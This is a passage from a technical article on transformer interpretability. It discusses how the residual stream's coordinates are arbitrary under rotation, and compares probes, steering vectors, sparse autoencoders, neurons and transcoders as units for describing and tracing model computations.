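The trace $\text{tr}(R)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation, so the expected distance with 512 coordinates is $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of $R$ also matched those of random rotations. McCann concludes that the models' axes differ by an essentially uniform random rotation.

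However, these two tests can hardly distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the coordinates. Suppose every coordinate in one model had an exact counterpart in the other, but in a random order. $R$ would then be a matrix of zeros and ones with, on average, a single 1 on the diagonal, and its distance from $I$ would be about $\sqrt{1022} = 31.97$. Its eigenvalues would be spread almost evenly around the unit circle, as they are for a random rotation. Training does not tie features to particular coordinate numbers, so we should expect a scrambled order even if the axes were fully canonical.

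McCann's third test is more informative. It measures the distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering, which would be zero if every coordinate had an exact counterpart. The distance was 29.6, so the axes of these models are far from canonical. De Varda and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

This test could easily miss a weak effect, though. If ten of the 512 coordinates had exact counterparts, the distance would fall by only about 0.3. McCann attributes the whole drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to picking the best of many reorderings. But a rough calculation for truly random rotations gives an average of at least 29.8, or at least 29.6 if the search can also flip signs. The measured value is therefore consistent with a slight alignment of the axes but does not prove it.

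The two studies are compatible. McCann shows that a coordinate number, or a direction written in stored coordinates, does not transfer from one model to another. De Varda and colleagues allow any coordinate to match any other, and find that the stored axes match slightly better than random ones.

McCann's broader claim that such models are the same up to a rotation is too strong. Even after the rotation, the autoencoder's code entries had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models, depending on the point in the stream. Without the rotation, the average was below 0.08.

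Coordinates largely keep the same roles within a single training run. McCann compared one Pythia-70m model after 3,000 steps with the same model after 143,000 steps and found that $R$ was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity matrix. By the formula above, the average diagonal entry of $R$ was about 0.72, whereas it was close to zero for models with different seeds.

### Following a coordinate through the layers

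A coordinate's values also tend to be correlated from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed all 4,096 stream coordinates, which they call "units", through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of 1,000 text samples, before each of the model's 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. The typical correlation between a coordinate's values at neighbouring points was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it increased in later layers. They describe this continuity as unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis.

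But the running sum makes this kind of continuity likely in any set of axes. Each layer adds an update $f$ to the coordinate's value $x$. If the update is uncorrelated with the value and varies $k$ times as much across texts, then

$$\text{corr}(x,\;x+f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

With $k = 0.75$, the correlation is 0.8, so it exceeds 0.8 whenever the updates vary less than three quarters as much as the existing total. Addition alone does not guarantee this, since a layer could write a large update or cancel what is already there. The updates in Llama 3.1 8B are small enough, but this finding concerns the stream as a whole. The same formula holds for any direction $u$, because $u \cdot (x + f) = u \cdot x + u \cdot f$ for the full vectors. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the angle between successive stream vectors shrinks through the layers, and rotating the coordinate axes does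 not change that angle.

They also plotted each coordinate's value on the horizontal axis and its rate of change from layer to layer on the vertical axis. The resulting curves made an average of 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Some turning is built into the plot, because the curve moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Any series that repeatedly rises and falls smoothly will therefore tend to circle clockwise, so random directions in the stream might well produce similar curves.

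Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled tokens and layers in their controls but did not rotate the axes, so their results do not show that single coordinates behave differently from other directions. This objection does not affect their findings about whole vectors. For example, they moved the stream vector to a different point partway through the model and found that in the middle layers it tended to return towards its usual path.

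## Describing what the residual stream contains

A statement about a single coordinate of the residual stream depends on the axes used to store it. Researchers therefore usually describe the information in the stream with directions, subspaces, curves or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Rotating a model rotates all of these along with the stream, so findings about them also hold for the rotated copy.

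### Directions

A **probe** is a vector $w$, fitted to labelled examples, whose dot product with the stream predicts a property of the text. A **steering vector** $v$ changes the stream instead of reading it. Researchers replace $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and watch what happens to the output. In a rotated model, $w$ becomes $Rw$ and $v$ becomes $Rv$:

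$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x \qquad\qquad R(x+\alpha v) = Rx + \alpha\,Rv$$

The probe returns the same number as before, and steering has the same effect on the output.

Suppose a stream with two coordinates represents feature A along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (−0.8, 0.6). If only A is present, with strength 5, the stream is (3, 4), and its dot product with A's direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If B is also present with strength 5, the stream becomes (−1, 7). A's strength and the dot product are both still 5, but both coordinates have changed. The rotation from the earlier examples turns A's direction into (1, 0) and B's into (0, 1), so the rotated model happens to have one coordinate for each feature.

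This dot product works because the two directions are at right angles. If B lay along (−0.6, 0.8), each unit of B would add 0.28 to the reading of A. Reading with the vector (5/6, 5/8) removes this interference, because its dot product is 1 with A's direction and 0 with B's. The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it. In a model with more features than dimensions, no reading vector can have a dot product of 0 with every other feature's direction.

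Directions can also come from the model itself. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. It measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final stream at the same and later positions, and averages this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors. Rotating the model turns $J_\ell$ into $RJ_\ell R^\top$ and $W_U$ into $W_U R^\top$, so these vectors rotate like any other direction.

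In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens vector for "Soccer" had a high score. They then swapped the stream's contents along two J-lens vectors, $v_s$ for "Soccer" and $v_t$ for "Rugby":

$$x \leftarrow x + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [v_s\;\; v_t], \quad c = V^{+}x$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ holds the amount of each of the two vectors in $x$. The model answered "Rugby". An intervention of this kind is evidence that the model uses the information. Antverg and Belinkov's results showed that a probe alone cannot provide such evidence.

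### Subspaces and curves

The swap changes the stream only within the plane that the two vectors span. In general, let the columns of a matrix $B$ be $k$ perpendicular vectors of length one. The projection of the stream $x$ onto their subspace is $BB^\top x$. In a rotated model, $x$ becomes $Rx$ and $B$ becomes $RB$, so the $k$ numbers in $B^\top x$ stay the same. Replacing $B$ with $BQ$, where $Q$ is a $k \times k$ rotation, leaves the projection unchanged because $BQQ^\top B^\top = BB^\top$. The axes inside a subspace are therefore as arbitrary as those of the whole stream.

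In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance, so representing the count takes a subspace rather than a single direction.

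A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which shows only that the curve advances fairly steadily in some direction. A corkscrew-shaped curve could give the same result, so the probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

The extra dimensions help the model compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$. If the model stored both numbers along single directions, the dot product of an attention head's query and key would be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows steadily with $i$ and does not peak near the end of the line. Now suppose that the model stores them on a circle, as $m(i) = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. A head that turns one of the circles by the angle $\omega\varepsilon$ can compute

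$$\cos\big(\omega(i - k + \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when $i = k - \varepsilon$, so the head responds $\varepsilon$ characters before the end of the line, whatever the line width (provided the counts span less than a full turn). The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose query and key weights align the two curves with such an offset. Several heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17, which the output of one head alone could not do.

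Two interventions support this account. Deleting the count subspace from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for that count, and added the average vector for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

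The curve is the natural unit of description here. Rotating the model rotates the curve but preserves every distance and angle along it. Any single direction, let alone any single coordinate, captures only part of the information about the count.

### Sparse autoencoders

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues noticed ten latents in a dictionary of ten million, which they had learned with a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two or three were active at a time. Earlier attempts to probe for the count without these latents had made little progress, because the researchers were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

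An SAE computes

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training typically minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where the second term pushes most latents to zero. Some versions instead keep only the largest $k$ latents, a rule called TopK. An SAE usually has many more latents than the stream has coordinates, so it describes the same vector with a new and larger set of axes.

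If the model is rotated by $R$, the SAE's encoder weights, decoder weights and decoder bias can be replaced with $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$, $RW_{\text{dec}}$ and $Rb_{\text{dec}}$. The value of every latent and the length of the reconstruction error then stay the same.

The activation function $g$ lets the SAE separate features that overlap. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros and leaves (1, 0, 0), the correct code. A linear encoder cannot zero out only the negative numbers, so it would have to leave some trace of the other two features. The method relies on sparsity, though. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, their dot products drop to 0.5 each.

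The stream's coordinates need no such function, since the stream only stores a sum. Latents with a ReLU pass the earlier test for computing units, because one can reorder or rescale them but not mix them. But they are units of the SAE, and the language model never computes $z$ when it runs normally. An analyst trains the SAE afterwards and chooses its size, sparsity and random seed, so a latent may or may not match something the network uses as a unit.

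### How latents depend on the analyst's choices

Larger SAEs often split a latent into several more specific ones. In one early example, a latent for base64 text became three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If larger SAEs only split latents, they would just give a finer description.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, including eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others overlapped with latents already in the smaller SAE, and some of these resembled several of its latents at once.

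Latents combine because of the sparsity penalty. To describe three colours and three shapes, an SAE could use six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. The larger code is sparser but hides that colour and shape vary independently. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

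A general latent can also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. On some words, these latents stay at zero because a more specific latent has absorbed the information, even though a linear probe on the stream still finds the letter. This happened more often in larger and sparser SAEs.

The latents an SAE learns depend even on the random seed used in training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 data with different seeds and ranked the latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

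Delisle and Tan trace this to the massive activations described earlier, which can put up to 99.9% of the stream's variance along one direction. TopK lets an SAE build this direction from many different groups of latents whose other components cancel. Deleting one latent from the group upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the latent looks important. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of matched latents in the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match, so a large part of each dictionary still depends on the seed.

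### What the reconstruction leaves out

The same dominant direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

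Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

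For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, researchers compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder vectors had to stay at or near random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Because the results are so close, such scores are weak evidence for the learned directions. The directions could still be better than random, because one restricted version only required each decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value. Such a vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

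SAEs probably miss some of the variance because their capacity is limited. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. These SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors than general-purpose ones, and a linear function of the stream could predict less of the error. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently missed linear structure that more specialised SAEs could capture.

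Curved representations may also cause error, since a few straight directions can only approximate a curve. Shi and colleagues point out that more latents may fit the curve more closely, so curvature does not prove that some error must always remain. They also warn that papers use "dark matter" for several measures of what SAEs miss, so the percentages are often not comparable.

### Additive but not linear

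Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all treat the residual stream as a sum of directions. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to justifying these tools by the transformer's architecture. Adding a steering vector also changes what later layers write, just as removing one write in the "cabinet" example changed what the next layer wrote.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input of 3 from the residual stream, and a steering vector adds −2. The neuron's output falls from 3 to 1. Doubling the steering strength lowers the input to −1 and the output to 0, so the second −2 has half the effect of the first. Normalisation and attention make the response even less predictable.

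Hewitt adds that the sum by itself gives no special advantage, since the activations of a network without residual connections are also a weighted sum, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others. The tools may work well, perhaps because residual connections make it easier to learn functions that use additive changes. Hewitt thinks researchers should judge the tools by how well they work.

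The rotation argument holds despite this objection because it requires only linear reads, additive writes and a normalisation that divides by length. Each layer can compute anything in between, so the whole network need not respond linearly. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a given direction means anything and what happens when someone adds it to the stream, and Hewitt's point is correct for those questions.

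A discovery from 2024 shows how a purely additive analysis can go wrong. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large writing vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen directions in the stream are nearly invisible to the unembedding, and these neurons write almost entirely along them. If $u$ is such a direction and a neuron adds $nu$, then, leaving out constants,

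$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U(x+nu)}{\lVert x+nu\rVert} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\lVert x+nu\rVert}$$

The neuron makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets 88% of their combined probability. If the vector's length doubles, the gap falls to 1 and the share to 73%, so the model is less confident but its first choice stays the same.

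To test this, the researchers set neurons to their average values, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six of the suspected neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. Splitting the logits into one contribution per component with $\sigma$ held fixed, as described earlier, would give these neurons almost no credit.

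### Directions privileged by content

Even if the choice of axes is arbitrary, some directions may matter more than others because of what they represent. This would not make any coordinate special, since the important directions would rotate with the model. Two studies from summer 2026 argue that trained models have such directions.

The first is the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens. It defines the "J-space" as the set of points built from a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with non-negative weights. This set is not a linear subspace, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions and together they can span the whole stream. At any moment, the J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the stream's variance. The paper compares the J-space to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use.

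To test whether the J-space part is special, the researchers split the recorded stream vector for a concept into that part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They repeated the swap experiment with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. The researchers acknowledge that the J-space part has some built-in advantage in naming a concept, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output.

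The model's weights provide further evidence. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but does not amplify the writing vectors of single neurons. Some of this amplification may follow from how J-lens vectors are defined, because directions with a large effect on the final stream are likely to be ones that later layers amplify. The attention results have a stronger control. Some heads copy J-lens vectors to later tokens faithfully and with high gain, but the researchers found no comparable group of heads when they gave all the vectors the same random rotation, which keeps the angles between them. The J-lens is only approximate. It covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

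*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, August 2026) proposed a different privileged direction, the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. Guda removed this direction from the stream and grouped the rest by how much it varied across prompts. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the prediction direction was at an average angle of about 84 to 87 degrees to the directions of greatest variance. Guda takes this as a sign that models keep most variation away from the prediction.

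But almost any direction would give a similar result. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any given axis and about 87 degrees from a subspace of twelve dimensions.

Guda scrambled one group of directions at every step while the same ten models continued 80 short story openings. Scrambling the group with the greatest variance changed the first token in 64% of cases. Scrambling the next group first changed the text after five or six tokens on average, and scrambling random directions did so after about 23. This is good evidence that the high-variance directions affect the output soonest. It is weaker evidence that the predicted token's direction organises them, because that direction is nearly at right angles to them and removing it hardly changes which directions vary most.

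Guda also compared the geometry of these groups with that of groups sorted by variance alone, and found larger differences between the groups when the prediction direction was taken out first. As Guda notes, the two methods also form their groups differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that direction. In an accompanying post, Guda identifies the missing control, which is to repeat the analysis with another token's unembedding vector.

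## Choosing the units when tracing a computation

Directions, curves and latents describe what the residual stream contains at one point in the model. To explain how a model gets from "The keys to the cabinet" to "are", a researcher must also find out which parts wrote the information and which used it. Because so many parts share the stream, Elhage and colleagues proposed studying the parts that send and receive information, and the connections between them, instead of the stream itself.

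### Virtual weights

Suppose an early layer has internal values $n$ and adds $W_{\text{write}}^{(1)}\,n$ to the stream. When a later layer reads the stream, the result includes the term

$$W_{\text{read}}^{(2)}\,W_{\text{write}}^{(1)}\,n$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{read}}^{(2)}W_{\text{write}}^{(1)}$ a matrix of **virtual weights**, because it acts like weights connecting the two layers directly. The virtual weight from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the first neuron's writing vector and the second neuron's reading vector. When the first neuron's value rises by one, the second neuron's input rises by this amount, ignoring normalisation and any effects through the layers in between. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, so every earlier neuron has two virtual weights to it.

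Rotating the stream leaves virtual weights unchanged:

$$\big(W_{\text{read}}^{(2)}R^\top\big)\big(R\,W_{\text{write}}^{(1)}\big) = W_{\text{read}}^{(2)}\,W_{\text{write}}^{(1)}$$

For example, suppose neuron A has the writing vector (2, 1) and a later neuron B has the reading vector (1, 3). The virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The rotation from the earlier examples turns these vectors into (2, −1) and (3, 1), and the virtual weight is still 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

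The contribution of each coordinate does change. In the original model, coordinate 1 contributes 2 and coordinate 2 contributes 3. In the rotated model, they contribute 6 and −1. A researcher who traced the connection through single coordinates would find that coordinate 2 contributes most of it in the original model but reduces it in the rotated one, although the connection between the two neurons is the same in both.

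If the neurons act on different tokens, an attention head has to move the information between them. The connection from token $j$ to token $i$ is then

$$A_{ij}\;w_{\text{read}}\cdot\big(W_O W_V\,w_{\text{write}}\big)$$

and the rotation cancels here too. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ depends on the text, but the rest of the product is fixed.

The same method works at the two ends of the model. The product $W_U W_E$ connects each input token directly to each output logit. This path carries no information about earlier tokens, so it can only help predict which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In small models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues could write the whole computation as a sum of such paths, given the attention patterns. An MLP layer interrupts a path with its activation function, so larger models also need units inside the MLP layers.

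### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron strengthens what it detects if its reading and writing vectors point in the same direction, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures this, and it's the same in every rotated copy of the model.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that some MLP neurons have reading and writing vectors with a very negative cosine similarity. They took this as a hint that these neurons free up room in the crowded residual stream by deleting what earlier layers wrote. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has reading vector $u$ and writing vector $-u$, where $u$ has length one. If the stream has a component of 3 along $u$, the neuron adds $-3u$, which clears that direction. They saw similar signs in some attention heads that mainly attend to the current token, and added that these neurons and heads might delete information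 only under certain conditions.

A gated neuron can do exactly that. If its ungated reading vector is $u$ and its writing vector is $-cu$, a strength of $s$ along $u$ becomes

$$s\,\big(1 - c\,\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\big)$$

ignoring normalisation. When Swish returns zero, nothing changes. When it returns $1/c$, the neuron clears the direction completely.

Gerstner and Schütze measured these similarities for every gated neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median similarity between the ungated reading vector and the writing vector was positive in early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. They call neurons that strengthen what they read "enrichment" neurons and those that weaken it "depletion" neurons.

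In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of neurons had a writing vector whose similarity to one of their reading vectors was at least 0.5 in absolute value. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached 50%. Across the whole model, more than 80% of these neurons were "conditional enrichment" neurons, whose gate reads a different direction from the one they strengthen.

The gate often detects the same concept in a different way. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions responds strongly and positively only when both are present, so it is more selective than a neuron with one reading direction.

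These results only partly support the 2021 hint. Neurons that remove what they read exist, but in gated models they are most common in the last few layers, where few layers remain to use any freed space. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons remove information the model no longer needs for predicting the next token. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in middle and later layers, where freeing space would be more useful. In GPT-2, which has plain neurons, earlier work found depletion mostly in early layers, so the hint may fit older models better.

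The study used only the weights, so it cannot show how much the neurons delete. Similarities close to 1 or −1 were rare, so most of these neurons write something related to what they read rather than an exact copy or its negative. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B removes the direction for "again" in some contexts but reinforces it in others, because Swish returns small negative numbers for some inputs.

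### A comparison of units in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested which units give the smallest circuits. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. The sentences range from "The parents", which needs "are", to "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have". Each is paired with a version that switches the subject from singular to plural or from plural to singular.

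The candidate units were MLP neurons; the coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream; and the latents of SAEs trained on those three vectors. The same unit at two tokens counted as two nodes. For each kind of unit, the researchers ranked the nodes on 300 sentence pairs, kept the $k$ highest-ranked as the circuit and tested that circuit on 40 new pairs.

The tests measure $m$, the average logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Let $m(M)$ be its value in the full model, $m(C)$ its value when every node outside the circuit $C$ is fixed at its average, $m(\bar{C})$ its value when every node inside the circuit is fixed instead, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when all nodes are fixed. Then

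$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do the task without it. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with all nodes fixed. If the difference is 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the rest working, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

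The researchers first ranked nodes with Integrated Gradients, a standard method. It moves a node's value in small steps from its value in the partner sentence to its value in the original, and averages the gradient of the logit difference over these steps. The node's score is this average multiplied by the total change in the node's value.

With this ranking, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. SAE latents still had a small advantage over neurons. The SAE circuits could also include a node for everything the SAE did not reconstruct.

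A second ranking method, RelP, removed the remaining gap. For each sentence, it treats the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and the sigmoid inside Swish as constants, which leaves only sums and products in the model. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the stream. If they are 3 and 4, a plain gradient method credits 12 to each, for a total of 24, although their product is 12. RelP halves both credits so that the total is correct. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank the nodes and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

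With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. RelP also made circuits of stream coordinates more faithful, but it helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs trained on the stream. When the researchers ranked nodes without using the partner sentences, the circuits needed were considerably smaller for neurons than for the other units, including stream coordinates and SAE latents.

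The highest-ranked MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers, and the highest-ranked stream coordinates tended to be in later layers. The highest-ranked neurons were spread more evenly through the model, so circuits built from neurons include more of the intermediate steps.

In phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", some neurons in the middle layers track whether the subject is singular or plural, and neurons in late layers at the last noun track the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages. Other neurons in the circuit have automatically generated descriptions with no obvious link to grammar, such as production processes in the chemical industry, so even a small circuit can be hard to understand.

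Tests on Gemma 2 2B gave about the same hundredfold difference between neurons and MLP outputs, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B. All these tests used sentences built from templates for one grammatical task, so the ratio may differ for other behaviour.

### Why neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons

Researchers had reason to think that circuits built from neurons are large. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier comparison on the same kind of task in Pythia-70M, where about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour but it took about 1,500 "neurons" to explain half of it. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work used MLP outputs as its neuron baseline.

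An MLP output is the vector that the layer adds to the stream after $W_{\text{out}}$ has combined the neurons' activations. Its entries are in the stream's arbitrary coordinates, so treating these entries as neurons in a comparison does not test the neurons.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of units matters. Suppose that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B carries the information that a subject is plural, that its writing vector is a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional stream, and that later layers read along the same direction. A circuit made of neurons then needs one node to capture the whole effect, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs about 500 nodes to capture half of it and about 1,800 to capture 90%. Real writing vectors are not completely random, and many neurons take part, but the difference is of the right order of magnitude.

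The old baseline's low score is therefore evidence against using residual stream coordinates as units, but it doesn't show how neurons compare with learned units.

### Tracing a chain of reasoning

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with a large effect on the output. They picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

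Multiplying the values of a group's neurons by a constant changed the model's first choice in a way that fitted the group's supposed role for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing just one neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons take part in the two steps. They do not show that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism, since the researchers chose them by hand from a much larger circuit, after excluding 12 others.

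### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The Texas experiment repeated one that Anthropic had carried out with learned units called transcoder latents. An SAE rebuilds a vector from a sparse code, whereas a **transcoder** predicts an MLP layer's output from its input:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\;g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This has the same form as a plain MLP layer, but it has more units and few are active at a time. Like a neuron, each latent has a reading vector and a writing vector, so virtual weights between latents work the same way.

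Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, argue for learned units because a language model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}_{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a_{\ell'}$$

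Here $a_{\ell'}$ denotes the latents of layer $\ell'$ and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. If several layers of the original model strengthen the same feature, one latent can represent the whole process, which makes the circuit shorter.

When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded very easy prompts and those the original model got wrong. Half is too low for the replacement to stand in for the model, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it may reach the answer in a different way.

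An **attribution graph** shows how the active latents in the corrected version affect one another. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the connections through the stream and the attention heads. Each latent's input is then the sum of the edges leading to it, plus any constant terms. A program removes the nodes with little effect on the output, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

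In one graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 along parallel paths. Some latents compute the last digit and others the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong.

Because the method copies the attention patterns, it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later worked together to replicate and extend the method and published their results on Neuronpedia.

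### Learned units or neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders reproduced the model's output better than a baseline that kept only the neurons with large values. Arora and colleagues object that the most relevant comparison would have been with attribution graphs built from neurons. They also argue that neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues say that their method can still give useful results when neurons replace transcoder latents.

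Some evidence suggests that transcoders can find a model's real units. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in their model with only 8 active neurons per layer for each token. They treated the neurons' writing vectors as the correct answer, so the best learned units were the ones most like the neurons. A transcoder's writing vectors were on average about 53% more similar to the correct ones than those of an SAE trained on the MLP outputs.

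Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same resemblance in ordinary language models. They first treated each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative values. For large gate inputs, Swish returns almost exactly its input, so a neuron's value is approximately

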